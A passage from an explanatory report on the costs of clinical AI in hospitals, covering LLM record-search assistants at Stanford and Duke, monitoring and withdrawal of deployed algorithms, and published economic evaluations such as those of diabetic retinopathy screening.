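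Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat window saves time worth $2.2 million a year. They assume that 100 people a day ask three questions each and that every answer saves 10 minutes of searching. That saves 50 hours a day, which they value at $120 an hour. They assume the same savings on all 365 days. With 250 working days, the total would be $1.5 million.

The 10 minutes is an assumption, but the model fees would be worth paying even if the true figure were much lower. At $120 an hour, an answer has to save only five seconds to cover its $0.16 cost. The cost of building the system matters much more. Stanford's IT department worked on it for about a year and a half, and Shah and colleagues put no price on that time. If ten people had worked on it full-time at $150,000 a year each, their pay would have come to $2.25 million, about as much as a year of the claimed time savings.

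Stanford also uses the same platform for seven automated tasks, and Shah and colleagues put the total savings at $6 million in the first year. Much of this is probably added revenue rather than lower spending. For example, one task finds patients who could move to a unit for less serious cases. It saves about $100,000 a year in staff time, but its main benefit is $2.4 million to $3.3 million in added revenue, paid by insurers and patients, because the hospital can fill the freed beds with sicker patients.

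The task also spares staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day, or roughly four hours of work. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that staff don't gain all four hours for other work, because people often save time in fragments too short to use. The nurses in Taiwan had the same problem with their handover documents.

### Falling prices and rising use

The bill for a model that charges by the token is:

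**total bill = number of questions × tokens per question × price per token**

Duke has tracked all three for Scout, an assistant similar to Stanford's. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used Scout for 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and early August 2026. Most of the users joined after 9 July 2026, when Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts.

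| Cost per task | February 2026 | First week of August | 30 days to 23 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $1.35 | $0.27 | $0.09 |
| Average | $3.48 | $1.12 | $0.25 |

The average cost per task fell by about two-thirds between February and August. But clinicians ran about ten times as many tasks a month in July as in February, so the total bill roughly tripled. The estimated weekly cost was $4,025 just before the launch and peaked at $11,926 at the end of July.

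By September, the fall in cost per task had probably more than offset the growth in use. At that month's average of $0.25 per task, the tasks from the busiest week would have cost about $2,700, less than Duke was spending before the launch. Use would have to rise about four and a half times for spending to return to its peak. That could happen, since only about a third of eligible clinicians had completed the required training by early August.

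Part of the saving came from Duke removing the option to select a patient's whole history with one click, although users can still enter the dates themselves. A task that searched the whole history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for one that searched the last 30 days. Yeh and colleagues based their estimates on token prices from around the start of 2026, and say that the models Scout uses have since become more than 70% cheaper per token.

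The number of users doesn't predict the bill well. In one week in June, the number of tasks rose by 55% while the number of active users rose by only 9%. The 20% of users who ran the most tasks per active day accounted for 60% of the cost. A forecast should also use the average cost per task instead of the median, because a few very long records account for much of the spending. At August's prices, a forecast based on the median would be $2,700 for 10,000 tasks, but they would cost about $11,200.

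One hospital's price may not apply at another. Over the whole period, a task at Duke cost about $1.70 on average, more than ten times as much as a question at Stanford. Scout processed only about 40% more text per task, so most of the gap came from the price per token, which was about seven times higher at Duke. The two hospitals may have used different models, and Duke's figure includes months when its developers were still working on efficiency.

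Use has grown quickly at Stanford too. By July 2026 ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and had processed 140 billion tokens, compared with 19 billion in its first three months (Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*).

Duke's estimate covers only the model fees. It leaves out the security review, which lasted from January to April 2026, and the training course, which 3,258 people had taken by late September. At an average of 11 minutes each, the course took about 600 hours, worth about $60,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. That is nearly half of the estimated $130,898 in model fees for the 11 months.

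### A model on the hospital's own machines

A hospital can avoid usage fees by running a model itself. Burns, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle*, studied this option for billing, using models to sort free text into categories. They found that some alternatives to models like ChatGPT were cheaper and more accurate for this task, and suggested combining local and commercial models. Natarajan and colleagues, citing this study, give the costs as more than $100,000 a year for an employee's salary and more than $200,000 for a server with the specialised chips that language models need.

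Buying one such server, using it for five years and hiring one person to run it costs a hospital at least $140,000 a year, not counting electricity, storage and repairs. The table shows how many questions clinicians would have to ask each year for usage fees to reach the same amount.

| Average fee per question | Where the fee comes from | Questions a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | Duke, September 2025 to August 2026 | 82,000 |
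| $0.25 | Duke, September 2026 | 560,000 |
| $0.16 | Stanford, late 2025 | 875,000 |

At the old token price, a server would have cost Duke about as much as the fees for the tasks it ran. After the price fell, Duke would have to run nearly seven times as many tasks for the server to cost no more than the fees. Clinicians were running tasks at almost that rate in Scout's busiest week, but a single server might not be able to handle that many. A hospital that buys a server for five years is assuming that the price of tokens won't fall much further.

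The cost of a server also hardly changes with use. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe a month-long pilot at a Belgian university hospital that ran the model Qwen3-235B on its own machines. Twenty-eight doctors had 482 conversations with it. If that hospital's system also cost $140,000 a year, each conversation would have cost about $24. The cost per conversation would fall quickly if more doctors used the system, but a small hospital may never have enough doctors.

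Hosting a model locally also keeps patients' data inside the hospital, which can make it easier to comply with privacy law. A local model stays the same until the hospital replaces it, whereas Stanford has to retest its automated tasks whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model. However, the model that saved money in the billing study may not be good enough to summarise a long medical history for a doctor, which is much harder than sorting text for billing.

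### The time it takes to check

In its training video, Stanford tells users to verify an answer before basing a decision on it. Shah and colleagues used another language model to compare 719 of ChatEHR's summaries with the patients' records. The average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). Half of the summaries had no more than one error of either kind. In an earlier sample, typical mistakes involved the order of events, test results and who had done what. Those summaries date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

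The time clinicians spend checking answers can easily cost more than the model. If they spent two minutes on each of Stanford's 300 answers a day, checking would take 10 hours and cost $1,200 at $120 an hour, compared with $48 in model fees. Checking also reduces the time saved. If it took as long as the search the model replaced, clinicians would save no time.

That seems to have happened with replies to patients' messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 doctors at a large academic hospital where a language model drafted their replies. A reply took 153 seconds on average when the doctors used a substantial part of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page, a difference that was not statistically significant. The nurses in Taiwan did save time, perhaps because a handover document mostly gathers facts from the record, while a doctor answering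 a patient has to decide what to say.

Software design can make checking faster. Scout links each statement to the note or test result it came from, and clinicians in a randomised trial at Duke finished their tasks 38% sooner with it. Stanford was planning similar links when Shah and colleagues wrote. They warn that people may stop checking once they get used to the tool. The time savings would then look larger, but more errors would get through.

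Experts also have to test a tool before others rely on it. At Duke in April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes added up drug doses incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write about medication could spot the mistakes. Duke then instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses.

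Duke's rules require clinicians to evaluate at least 30 test runs before a group of about 6 to 20 people can share a saved prompt. By August 2026, users had saved and run 752 prompts. Testing all of them this way would take 3,760 hours, assuming ten minutes per run. At $100 an hour, that would cost $376,000, nearly three times Scout's model fees for the whole period. Duke avoids most of that work by letting people use their own prompts without a review, but they then have to check every answer themselves.

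The most complete account of such testing comes from Hyperscribe, a system that listens to a patient's visit and turns the conversation into entries in the patient record, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the company that makes Hyperscribe, reported both the clinicians' hours and the computing costs in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. Twenty clinicians compared the system's output for 823 visits and wrote criteria for what a good result should contain. This took 919 hours, including training, far more than Stanford's audit of its two mortality models.

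Shah, Hines and colleagues put the cost of one set of criteria at $29.50 for about 18 minutes of work, which implies a rate of $100 an hour. At that rate, the clinicians' 919 hours cost about $92,000. Computing cost $25,334, even though it covered seven versions of the system and about 57,000 test notes. Clinicians' time made up almost four-fifths of the combined cost.

The balance changes as the developers release more versions, because they can reuse the same criteria. Testing another version costs only about $3,600 in computing, so they can afford to test often, which can reveal savings. For example, sending the simpler steps to smaller models cut the computing cost of a note by an estimated 20% to 30%, with no measurable loss of quality.

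A language model can also write the criteria, for about $0.02 a set. But a model with the same weaknesses as the system it is testing could miss an error like the one with the drug doses. A developer could use the model's criteria for most cases and save clinicians' time for high-risk ones.

### Lower test costs in simulated cases

Language models can also suggest diagnoses and decide which tests to order, which could affect spending far more than usage fees do. Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh the cost of each test. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials (Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026)). On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%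 against 47%. Its estimated testing costs were also lower in both sets of cases, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports.

An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), gives dollar amounts for the hard cases. The figures for MAI-DxO come from the technology news site The Decoder.

| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
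|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3, a later OpenAI model | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, using o3 | 80% | $2,397 |

MAI-DxO was about as accurate as o3 alone at less than a third of the cost, which shows that a system can be designed to order fewer tests without losing accuracy. Its saving compared with physicians was much smaller, at $566 per case, or 19%.

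These amounts are prices for simulated care. The researchers charged $300 for each round of questions to the patient and took test prices from an American health system's 2023 list. The $2,397 excludes a hospital's costs for the MAI-DxO software, connecting it to the records, testing it locally and having doctors check its advice. If those costs came to more than $566 per case, the hospital would spend more than before, even if the system saved as much on tests as it did in the simulation.

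The simulation also can't show whether patients would do better, because nobody was treated. Another language model stood in for the medical record and made up realistic results for tests that the original doctors had never ordered. In *의사보다 낫네*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, Park (2026) notes the criticism that the study used generalists, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

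Evidence from ordinary visits suggests that following AI treatment plans could raise costs. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) tested 24 AI systems by giving them the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits and asking for a treatment plan. At Medicare's prices, the tests and referrals in the AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. In two-thirds of the visits the physician had ordered no tests, and every AI system recommended some. Telling the systems to consider costs narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

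The two studies' findings are compatible. Hard cases need many tests whether a doctor or a system chooses them, so a system that chooses well can save money. Most people who see a doctor need few tests or none, so a system that always suggests some will add costs. Some of the extra tests might find a serious illness, but the comparison of treatment plans measured only what the plans would cost.

ChatEHR and Scout mostly find and summarise what is already in the record, and Duke designed Scout not to recommend treatment, which limits the risk of added tests and referrals. If a hospital used a model for treatment plans, those tests and referrals could easily cost more than the software. The AI plans cost $217 more per visit than the physicians' plans. If doctors followed them in only one visit in 100, the average cost per visit would rise by $2.17, more than 13 times what Stanford paid per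 question.

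## Keeping systems running and taking them out: Mayo Clinic, UW Health and two withdrawals

Stanford has to retest ChatEHR's automated tasks whenever a supplier changes the language model behind them. A system can also get worse when its own software stays the same, because the hospital's scanners, record software and patients change. A hospital therefore pays to maintain a system for as long as the system is in use, and then pays to remove it.

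### Why unchanged software gets worse

A model works best on data similar to the data it was trained on. A new scanner may produce images unlike any in the training data. A change in patients or medical practice can make an old pattern misleading, which may be why the University of Pennsylvania's mortality model got worse during the pandemic. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) reports that a national model used by the US Veterans Health Administration had a falling positive predictive value and more false positives over time.

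Other faults arise outside the model. If staff rename a type of scan, the images may never reach the software. Supplier updates can also cause faults, and *From model failure to system harm* notes that records don't reliably link new software versions to problems that appear later. A hospital may then struggle to tell whether an update caused a fault.

Sculley and colleagues at Google gave an early account of this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). In programming, a shortcut creates technical debt when it saves time now but makes later changes more expensive. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning creates a lot of this debt because the model is only a small part of the system. Much of the rest collects, checks and delivers data, often from sources that other teams control. For instance, the people who rename a scan may not know that an algorithm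 depends on the old name.

### Seventeen algorithms at Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019. Most outline or measure organs on scans, or process the images, and together the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo monitors them.

| How often | What staff check | Who does it |
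|---|---|---|
| Daily | Crashes, high memory use and errors that users report | IT staff, who get automatic emails and users' reports |
| Weekly | Number of runs, failures, and changes in scanners, settings and patients | The AI team, with dashboards for managers |
| Yearly | Causes of failure, and what users think of the algorithm | The AI team, for a radiology AI committee |

Mayo began most of this work only in spring 2024. Before then, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing, which delayed their reports.

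After a type of MRI scan was renamed, the algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain stopped receiving images. The team noticed because its weekly count of runs fell to zero. Staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the rules for sending it images. The count for a prostate algorithm also fell to zero after a change in Mayo's technical systems. A similar model was already in use, so Mayo retired the prostate algorithm instead of repairing it.

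A slower failure affected an algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain. Specialists correct its outlines and turn them into 3D images. When it failed, they had to draw the outlines themselves, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. Each failure looked like a separate problem until the annual review compared them. Most came from large images with thin slices, which Mayo's new CT scanners often produced. The algorithm often ran for more than an hour on these images before failing, longer than a specialist needed to do the job without it.

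The algorithm ran about 159 times a week. If 5% of the runs failed, and the extra 25 minutes were all working time, the specialists lost about 170 hours a year. Mayo ended the long waits by no longer sending the large images to the algorithm, but the specialists still had to outline the arteries in those images by hand until a new model was ready. The new model was part of the cost of the new scanners, though few hospitals would think to include it in the scanner budget.

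Cook and colleagues give no staff hours or costs for the monitoring itself. If monitoring each algorithm took one hour a week, the total would be 884 hours a year, about half of a full-time job, or $88,400 at an assumed $100 an hour. One algorithm, which measures body composition, accounts for nearly four-fifths of all runs, and monitoring it would cost about one cent per run. Monitoring an algorithm that runs four times a week would cost $25 per run. A hospital with several rarely used algorithms should ask whether each is worth that much.

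Most of these checks show whether an algorithm ran, not whether its answer was right. Mayo relies on staff to report wrong answers and, for three algorithms, also compares the output with outlines that specialists have corrected. Use is also hard to measure, because a radiologist may look at a result without recording it, and one new user confirmed body composition results by mistake while looking for kidney stone measurements.

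*Beyond the model* (Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of four predictive models. According to Wang and Wang, this account and Mayo's both support giving each system a technical owner and an operational owner, with scheduled checks and a clear route for reporting problems. The nerve fibre algorithm shows why two owners help, because the AI team could see that the images had stopped but had to ask the MRI staff why.

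### A missing list of diagnoses at UW Health

In June 2024 UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, began testing software from the company Abridge with 20 clinicians. The software listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, describe the first months of the test. Their team included Abridge staff.

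UW Health's old note template automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician had entered during the visit, which reminded the clinician to support each one in the note. The project team removed the list to simplify the template, expecting the AI's text to cover the same diagnoses. The accuracy of diagnosis coding then fell from 79% to 35%. Some notes mentioned diagnoses missing from the visit's official list, while others failed to support diagnoses that were on it, which can lead an insurer to refuse payment. In a third group, a vague code had replaced a more specific one.

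Professional coders found the problem by reading the records of 797 visits. The team put an automatically updated list of diagnoses back into the template and retrained the clinicians, and accuracy rose to 80%. The fault was in the template, so a test of the AI software alone would have missed it.

UW Health also had a dashboard and a statistical test for detecting such problems, but they would probably have missed this one. The test tracked how often clinicians used the software, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked outside normal hours, but not coding accuracy, which had collapsed. In the four weeks around the problem, time spent on notes rose by about 26 minutes a day and the other two measures got slightly worse, but all three changes could have been due to chance.

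The coders spent 598 hours on their reviews. To see whether that was worthwhile, suppose each badly coded visit takes ten minutes to correct. The 20 clinicians saw about 550 patients a week. If the accuracy figures represent shares of visits, the fault affected about 240 more visits a week and created 40 hours of correction work a week. The fault would have had to last about 15 weeks before the corrections took as long as the reviews, or less than five weeks with the 66 clinicians in UW Health's later trial. Counting refused insurance claims would shorten both periods.

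A much smaller review could have caught this fall from 79% to 35%. Comparing 25 visits from before the change with 25 from after it would give roughly a 90% chance of detecting it. If the 598 hours all went on the 797 visits, each visit took about 45 minutes to review, so each set of 25 would take about 19 hours. Smaller declines take much more reviewing to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 79% to 70%, the coders would need to review about 370 visits from each period, which would take nearly 280 hours per set. A hospital therefore has to decide how large a decline it can tolerate before it can say what monitoring will cost.

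UW Health replaced most of the manual review with a language model, which checked 30,468 visits over three months. Its scores closely tracked the coders' scores, but it covered only the ten most common diagnoses and missed about a third of the coders' codes. It can probably detect falling accuracy, but it is less reliable for judging a single note. The model also needs monitoring, a problem that regulatory consultant Hugh Harvey raised at a radiology conference in 2026, as AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* reports.

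### Who is responsible for monitoring

UW Health found its fault because it had asked coders to look. Many health systems seem to have no such arrangement. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the United States, including clinical data specialists, doctors, computer scientists and lawyers. Nearly all knew that models get worse over time, and most could describe a failure, but hospitals had usually discovered these failures by chance. One computer scientist had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. If the template fault at UW Health had lasted that long, it would have created about 1,050 hours of correction work for the first 20 clinicians alone.

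Owens and colleagues use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where several professions work on a system but none is responsible for maintaining it. A machine learning researcher told them that checking a model in clinical use was not a researcher's job. Others thought IT departments were too busy with old software, and that doctors had neither the time nor the training. People who do take on the work may not stay. One interviewee could afford only junior engineers, who left for better-paid jobs once they had learned how the models worked. The hospital then has to pay for the training again.

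Owens and colleagues also argue that hospitals may benefit from not looking for harm, since the law doesn't always hold them liable for harm they say they never knew about. The interviews support this less well, because the experts quoted talk more about a fear of being left behind and a shortage of staff, which would keep hospitals from looking even if they wanted to know. The interviewees also came partly from the researchers' own contacts, so they may not be typical. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced maintenance plan, but at least one large hospital group, Mayo, has built one.

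One interviewee suggested copying the rules for American hospital laboratories, which require each laboratory to have a director responsible for the quality of its tests. A hospital with a similar director for AI could budget for a salary, instead of relying on scattered hours of work that nobody counts. Hospitals in the European Union will have less freedom to go without such a director. DI Europe's *Ethical AI* reports that Harvey told the 2026 conference that buyers are as responsible as suppliers for monitoring a system.

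### A chatbot that lost its most useful data

Maintenance can also become a reason to stop using a system. Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026), in *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, followed a chatbot, under the pseudonym ChatAI, at a government hospital with about 2,000 beds in Southeast Asia. Staff could use it on their phones to look up duty rosters, drug information and clinical guidelines, but it made no diagnoses. In a trial in the emergency department, the time needed to find out who was on duty fell from two or three minutes to between five and ten seconds.

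The hospital launched ChatAI more widely in December 2023. To limit the expense, managers bought 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff and gave the first ones to senior doctors. Many of these doctors had little use for the chatbot because they could find the same information on their office computers. The project team then reassigned licences to junior doctors and nurses, who spent more of the day on the move, and use rose fourfold. Buying fewer licences did not reduce the cost of the secure hosting that the government's data rules required, so the set-up and hosting costs were spread over fewer users.

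Keeping the information current took more work than the trial had suggested. Each department had to upload its own documents, with little benefit to the staff who did it. After the launch, the agency in charge of the hospital's IT began requiring approval for every upload and couldn't keep up. Around July 2024, the hospital replaced its roster software. The new roster app couldn't connect to ChatAI, and the government's security rules didn't allow the connection anyway. ChatAI lost its most popular information, although its own software worked as well as before. Many users switched to the new app, and some departments switched to a shared folder system that also worked on phones.

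At the end of the first year, the hospital had to decide whether to buy another 1,000 licences. The project team compared the low use with the cost of licences, hosting and support staff, and recommended closing the chatbot. The hospital shut it down on 28 February 2025, less than 15 months after the launch. Yeow and colleagues give no figures for these costs. A list of the software due for replacement in the next two years might have revealed the roster problem before the hospital paid for the installation.

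### A week's notice for a chest X-ray tool

ChatAI had few users left when it was withdrawn, but a hospital may also have to remove a tool that staff value. *Responsible AI Off-Boarding in Radiology* (Packer, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at an NHS trust two months after the trust withdrew software that sorted chest X-rays by urgency. *Evolution of radiology staff perspectives during artificial intelligence (AI) implementation* (Togher, Dean and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of radiology staff before and after what was probably the same tool was introduced. That tool flagged suspected lung cancer so that patients could have a CT scan the same day.

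Susan Shelmerdine, a radiologist who worked on both studies, described what appears to be this withdrawal at the 2026 conference. While a hospital in south-west London used the software, patients with abnormal X-rays waited less time for a CT scan, though other changes may have contributed. The hospital withdrew the tool in 2025 because the funding ran out. Staff, who had used it for two years, got one week's notice.

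Only 40 of the 187 staff invited to Packer and colleagues' survey (21.4%) answered. Of these, 28 thought AI had benefited patients, about the same share as in the earlier surveys. Fourteen (35%) reported a logistical burden, compared with 26% late in the period of use, but with so few answers the difference could easily be due to chance.

Radiographers and radiologists seem to have experienced the withdrawal differently. According to AuntMinnieEurope's report of the talk, radiographers had been explaining suspicious findings to patients and arranging urgent scans without extra staff, and they were relieved when it stopped. Some trainee radiologists no longer felt able to report X-rays confidently without the software. That loss of confidence would be serious, like the possible loss of skill among the Polish colonoscopy doctors, but the survey offers little evidence of it because only five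 respondents wrote X-ray reports, and just one of them mentioned having come to rely on the tool.

Packer and colleagues recommend assessing the effects of a withdrawal beforehand, phasing the tool out and supporting staff afterwards. Phasing it out means paying for the software a little longer. Three more months would cost an average English trust, with 56,000 chest X-rays a year, £14,000 at the notional £1 per scan. A trust whose funding has already run out won't have that money unless it set it aside when it bought the software. If the government's rollout to every English trust goes ahead, a trust that has withdrawn its tool may pay for installation and training twice.

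### What removal involves

The table lists work from these cases and tasks that Wang and Wang advise hospitals to plan for. Some withdrawals won't involve all of these tasks.

| Work | Who would usually do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to stop | Project team and managers | The review of ChatAI's costs and use |
| Disconnecting the software | IT staff | Mayo's prostate algorithm |
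| Exporting data and keeping required records | IT and data protection staff | None described |
| Ending the contract | Purchasing staff and lawyers | A billing tool at FMOL Health |
| Moving users to another system | Trainers and the users themselves | ChatAI's users, who moved to existing systems |
| Going back to working without AI | Clinicians | Staff who read X-rays in London |
| Reviewing what went wrong | Project team and supplier | Meetings about ChatAI after the shutdown |

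None of this work has a published cost. Packer and colleagues asked about staff opinions rather than the hours the work took. Wang and Wang also mention a large health system that had launched ten AI systems and retired two, but they give no figure for the resources used. If each of ChatAI's 1,000 licence holders had needed just 15 minutes to learn where to find the same information elsewhere, they would have spent 250 hours in total.

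A hospital that switches suppliers has to remove the old system and do most of the work of a new installation. Sometimes the supplier forces the switch by leaving the market, as Bayer did with radiology AI platforms, which let a hospital use many companies' products through a single service. Bayer's departure affected nearly 10% of all spending on such platforms, according to an estimate in AuntMinnieEurope's *Major shake-up looms for AI platform sector*. The cost to each hospital is unknown, but integration costs vary so widely that reconnecting even one product could be trivial or very expensive.

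Hospitals can presumably switch more easily between products that are separate from the patient record, but these products can make more work for clinicians. Wang and Wang cite an English evaluation of note-writing software in which products built into the record needed new templates and testing. Separate products were easier to start using, but clinicians had to copy the text into the record by hand. If copying took 30 seconds per patient, a clinician with 20 patients a day would spend ten minutes a day on it.

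Withdrawing from an AI system costs a hospital less before anyone depends on it. FMOL Health, a hospital group in Louisiana, ended its contract for an AI billing tool before launch because installation was far more complex than the supplier had said, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. The group still lost the time its staff had spent on the project, but it had no users to retrain.

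## What economic evaluations of medical AI count and leave out

A hospital that has never installed or removed an AI system has no records of its own to learn from, so it may turn to published economic evaluations, which compare the costs and effects of two or more ways of providing care. Most find medical AI worth its cost, but many leave out the staff time and set-up work that proved expensive at Duke and in the English trusts.

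### What the reviews found

*Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 117 economic evaluations. Most reported that AI saved money or was good value. But only 28% included implementation costs, and 57% included operating costs.

Part of the reason is that many of the systems were not ready for hospitals. Godoy Junior and colleagues rated each one on a nine-level scale of maturity and put 63% at level 4 or 5, which they consider an early stage of development. If no hospital has installed a system, researchers have to guess the cost of installing it or leave that cost out. They also have to guess how accurate the system will be on ordinary patients. The review found other recurring risks of bias, such as poor access to the data behind a model and too little testing of uncertain assumptions.

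Lucy Gregory, a health economist at the consultancy Hardian Health, presented a review of 31 economic evaluations of radiology AI at a 2026 conference, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*. Nearly all the evaluations found their AI tool cost-effective, but fewer than half counted the cost of adopting it. Only one tracked long-term outcomes, following patients for a median of 8.8 years.

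Since such long studies are rare, Gregory suggests judging tools by their cost per correct diagnosis. That would make evaluations quicker, but a tool would get credit for finding disease that would never have caused harm. Colonoscopy software could score very well, since the extra growths it finds are mostly small adenomas.

Isabel Molwitz, a radiologist in Hamburg, and her colleagues screened 1,879 studies of AI published over nearly 15 years. Only 1% quantified AI's economic effects and met the review's other criteria, according to RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*. Molwitz says that modelling studies often show lower costs than real-world data do. She found the clearest benefits in a few uses, including software that speeds up MRI scans so that a scanner can take more patients.

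El Arab and Al Moosa (2025), in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, reached a more favourable view after reviewing 19 studies, and some of their examples are hard to dismiss. One algorithm picks out people in the UK who may have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Screening them cost £4,847 to £5,544 per QALY. The programme's extra cost could more than triple before it reached £20,000 per QALY, so omitting an IT cost would probably not change the conclusion. In Los Angeles, a model projected that using software to check remotely whether tuberculosis patients take their drugs would save $2,226 per patient compared with having staff watch them.

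Other studies in the review have less room for error, including the colonoscopy model by Areia and colleagues, which assumed about twice the improvement in detection that later trials found. El Arab and Al Moosa warn that many of the 19 studies left out the costs of infrastructure, integration and maintenance, so the reported benefits may be too high.

They also argue that models with fixed accuracy exaggerate the benefits of AI by ignoring how it improves with use. Ignoring an improvement should instead make a model underestimate the benefits. Assuming fixed accuracy overstates them only if the software's performance declines, as it did at the University of Pennsylvania.

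The result of an evaluation can also depend on which patients it covers. Auguste, Ghiasvand and colleagues, in *Cost-effectiveness of radiologist reading of chest CT scans assisted by software*, modelled AI that helps radiologists find and measure small spots on the lung. In lung cancer screening, reading scans with AI cost less and produced better health than reading them without it, but the reverse was true for patients scanned because of symptoms. The difference depended on how many people had repeat scans for spots that turned out not to be cancer. The evidence behind the model was thin, but a hospital that bought the software for its chest clinic because of the screening result could be making a mistake.

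### Photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage blood vessels in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness. Early treatment can prevent much of this blindness, so screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes* reports that the English programme produces about 13 million images a year and that up to three trained graders review them. AI can do some of this grading, so it could save labour in the same way as in breast screening.

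*Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 economic studies of such screening. It classifies 13 as favouring AI, two as not favouring it, and three as having mixed results. About a third of the studies reported financial ties to AI companies. Four of the 18 also appear in the review by El Arab and Al Moosa, so the two reviews do not independently confirm each other.

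One of those four is a Singapore study based on 39,006 patients in the national screening programme. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared the actual cost of human grading with the simulated cost of two ways of using AI. In one, the software alone decided who needed to see a specialist, and in the other, human graders checked the patients it flagged.

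| | Specificity | Cost per patient per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 99.2% | $77 |
| Software alone | 81.8% | $66 |
| Software, then human graders | 99.6% | $62 |

Full automation removes the most labour, but false alarms kept it from being the cheapest option. If 50 of every 1,000 patients need a specialist, software with a sensitivity of 90% flags 45 of them, along with 173 who don't. If the software works alone, all 218 go to a specialist. If graders check those patients' photographs first, only about four of the 173 still go. Full automation therefore saves 218 gradings but adds 169 specialist visits, so it would be cheaper only if a visit cost less than about 1.3 times as much as a grading.

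The study assumed that all three methods found the same share of cases, so it compared only costs. That assumption favors the combined method, in which no human sees the photographs that the software clears. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested that arrangement on 6,904 photographs. Ophthalmologists had to review only 7% to 8% of them for diabetic retinopathy, but sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%, which means 33 more missed cases for every 1,000 photographs that show the disease. Whether the $15 saving per patient is worth the additional missed cases depends on how many of them a later screening would catch in time.

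The most accurate software may not be the best value. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined this for China in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence*, using 1,100 scenarios. According to the review by Leigh and colleagues, the most accurate model had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 87.7%, but a model with 96.9% sensitivity and 80.3% specificity was better value, because a missed case can lead to blindness while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary visit. In rural areas, where the journey to a specialist is longer, the best-value model had a lower sensitivity and fewer false alarms.

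Programmes in routine use show how much the number of flagged patients can vary. At a Spanish hospital, general practitioners use software called NaIA-RD when they grade retinal photographs. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* calculated what would have happened in 22,962 screenings if the software had done the first grading alone. It would have referred 27% of cases, while the doctors referred 15%. Human readings would still have fallen by about three-quarters, because nobody would have looked at the cases the software cleared.

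*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* describes a test of a different product in a diabetes clinic. The product flagged one in three patients under 65 and one in two with type 1 diabetes, which often begins in childhood. It missed nobody who needed a referral, but few patients needed one. A clinic with many young patients would have far more photographs to check than one would expect from the Singapore figures.

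### Unreadable photographs and missed appointments

Some retinal photographs are too dark or blurred for the software to grade. Economic studies seldom include the cost of retaking them or referring the patient to a specialist, although *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in a Tertiary Care Hospital*, a Quebec evaluation, did count the cost of inconclusive results. The accuracy figures that economic studies rely on may also leave out patients whose photographs couldn't be graded. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies had excluded unreadable images from their results.

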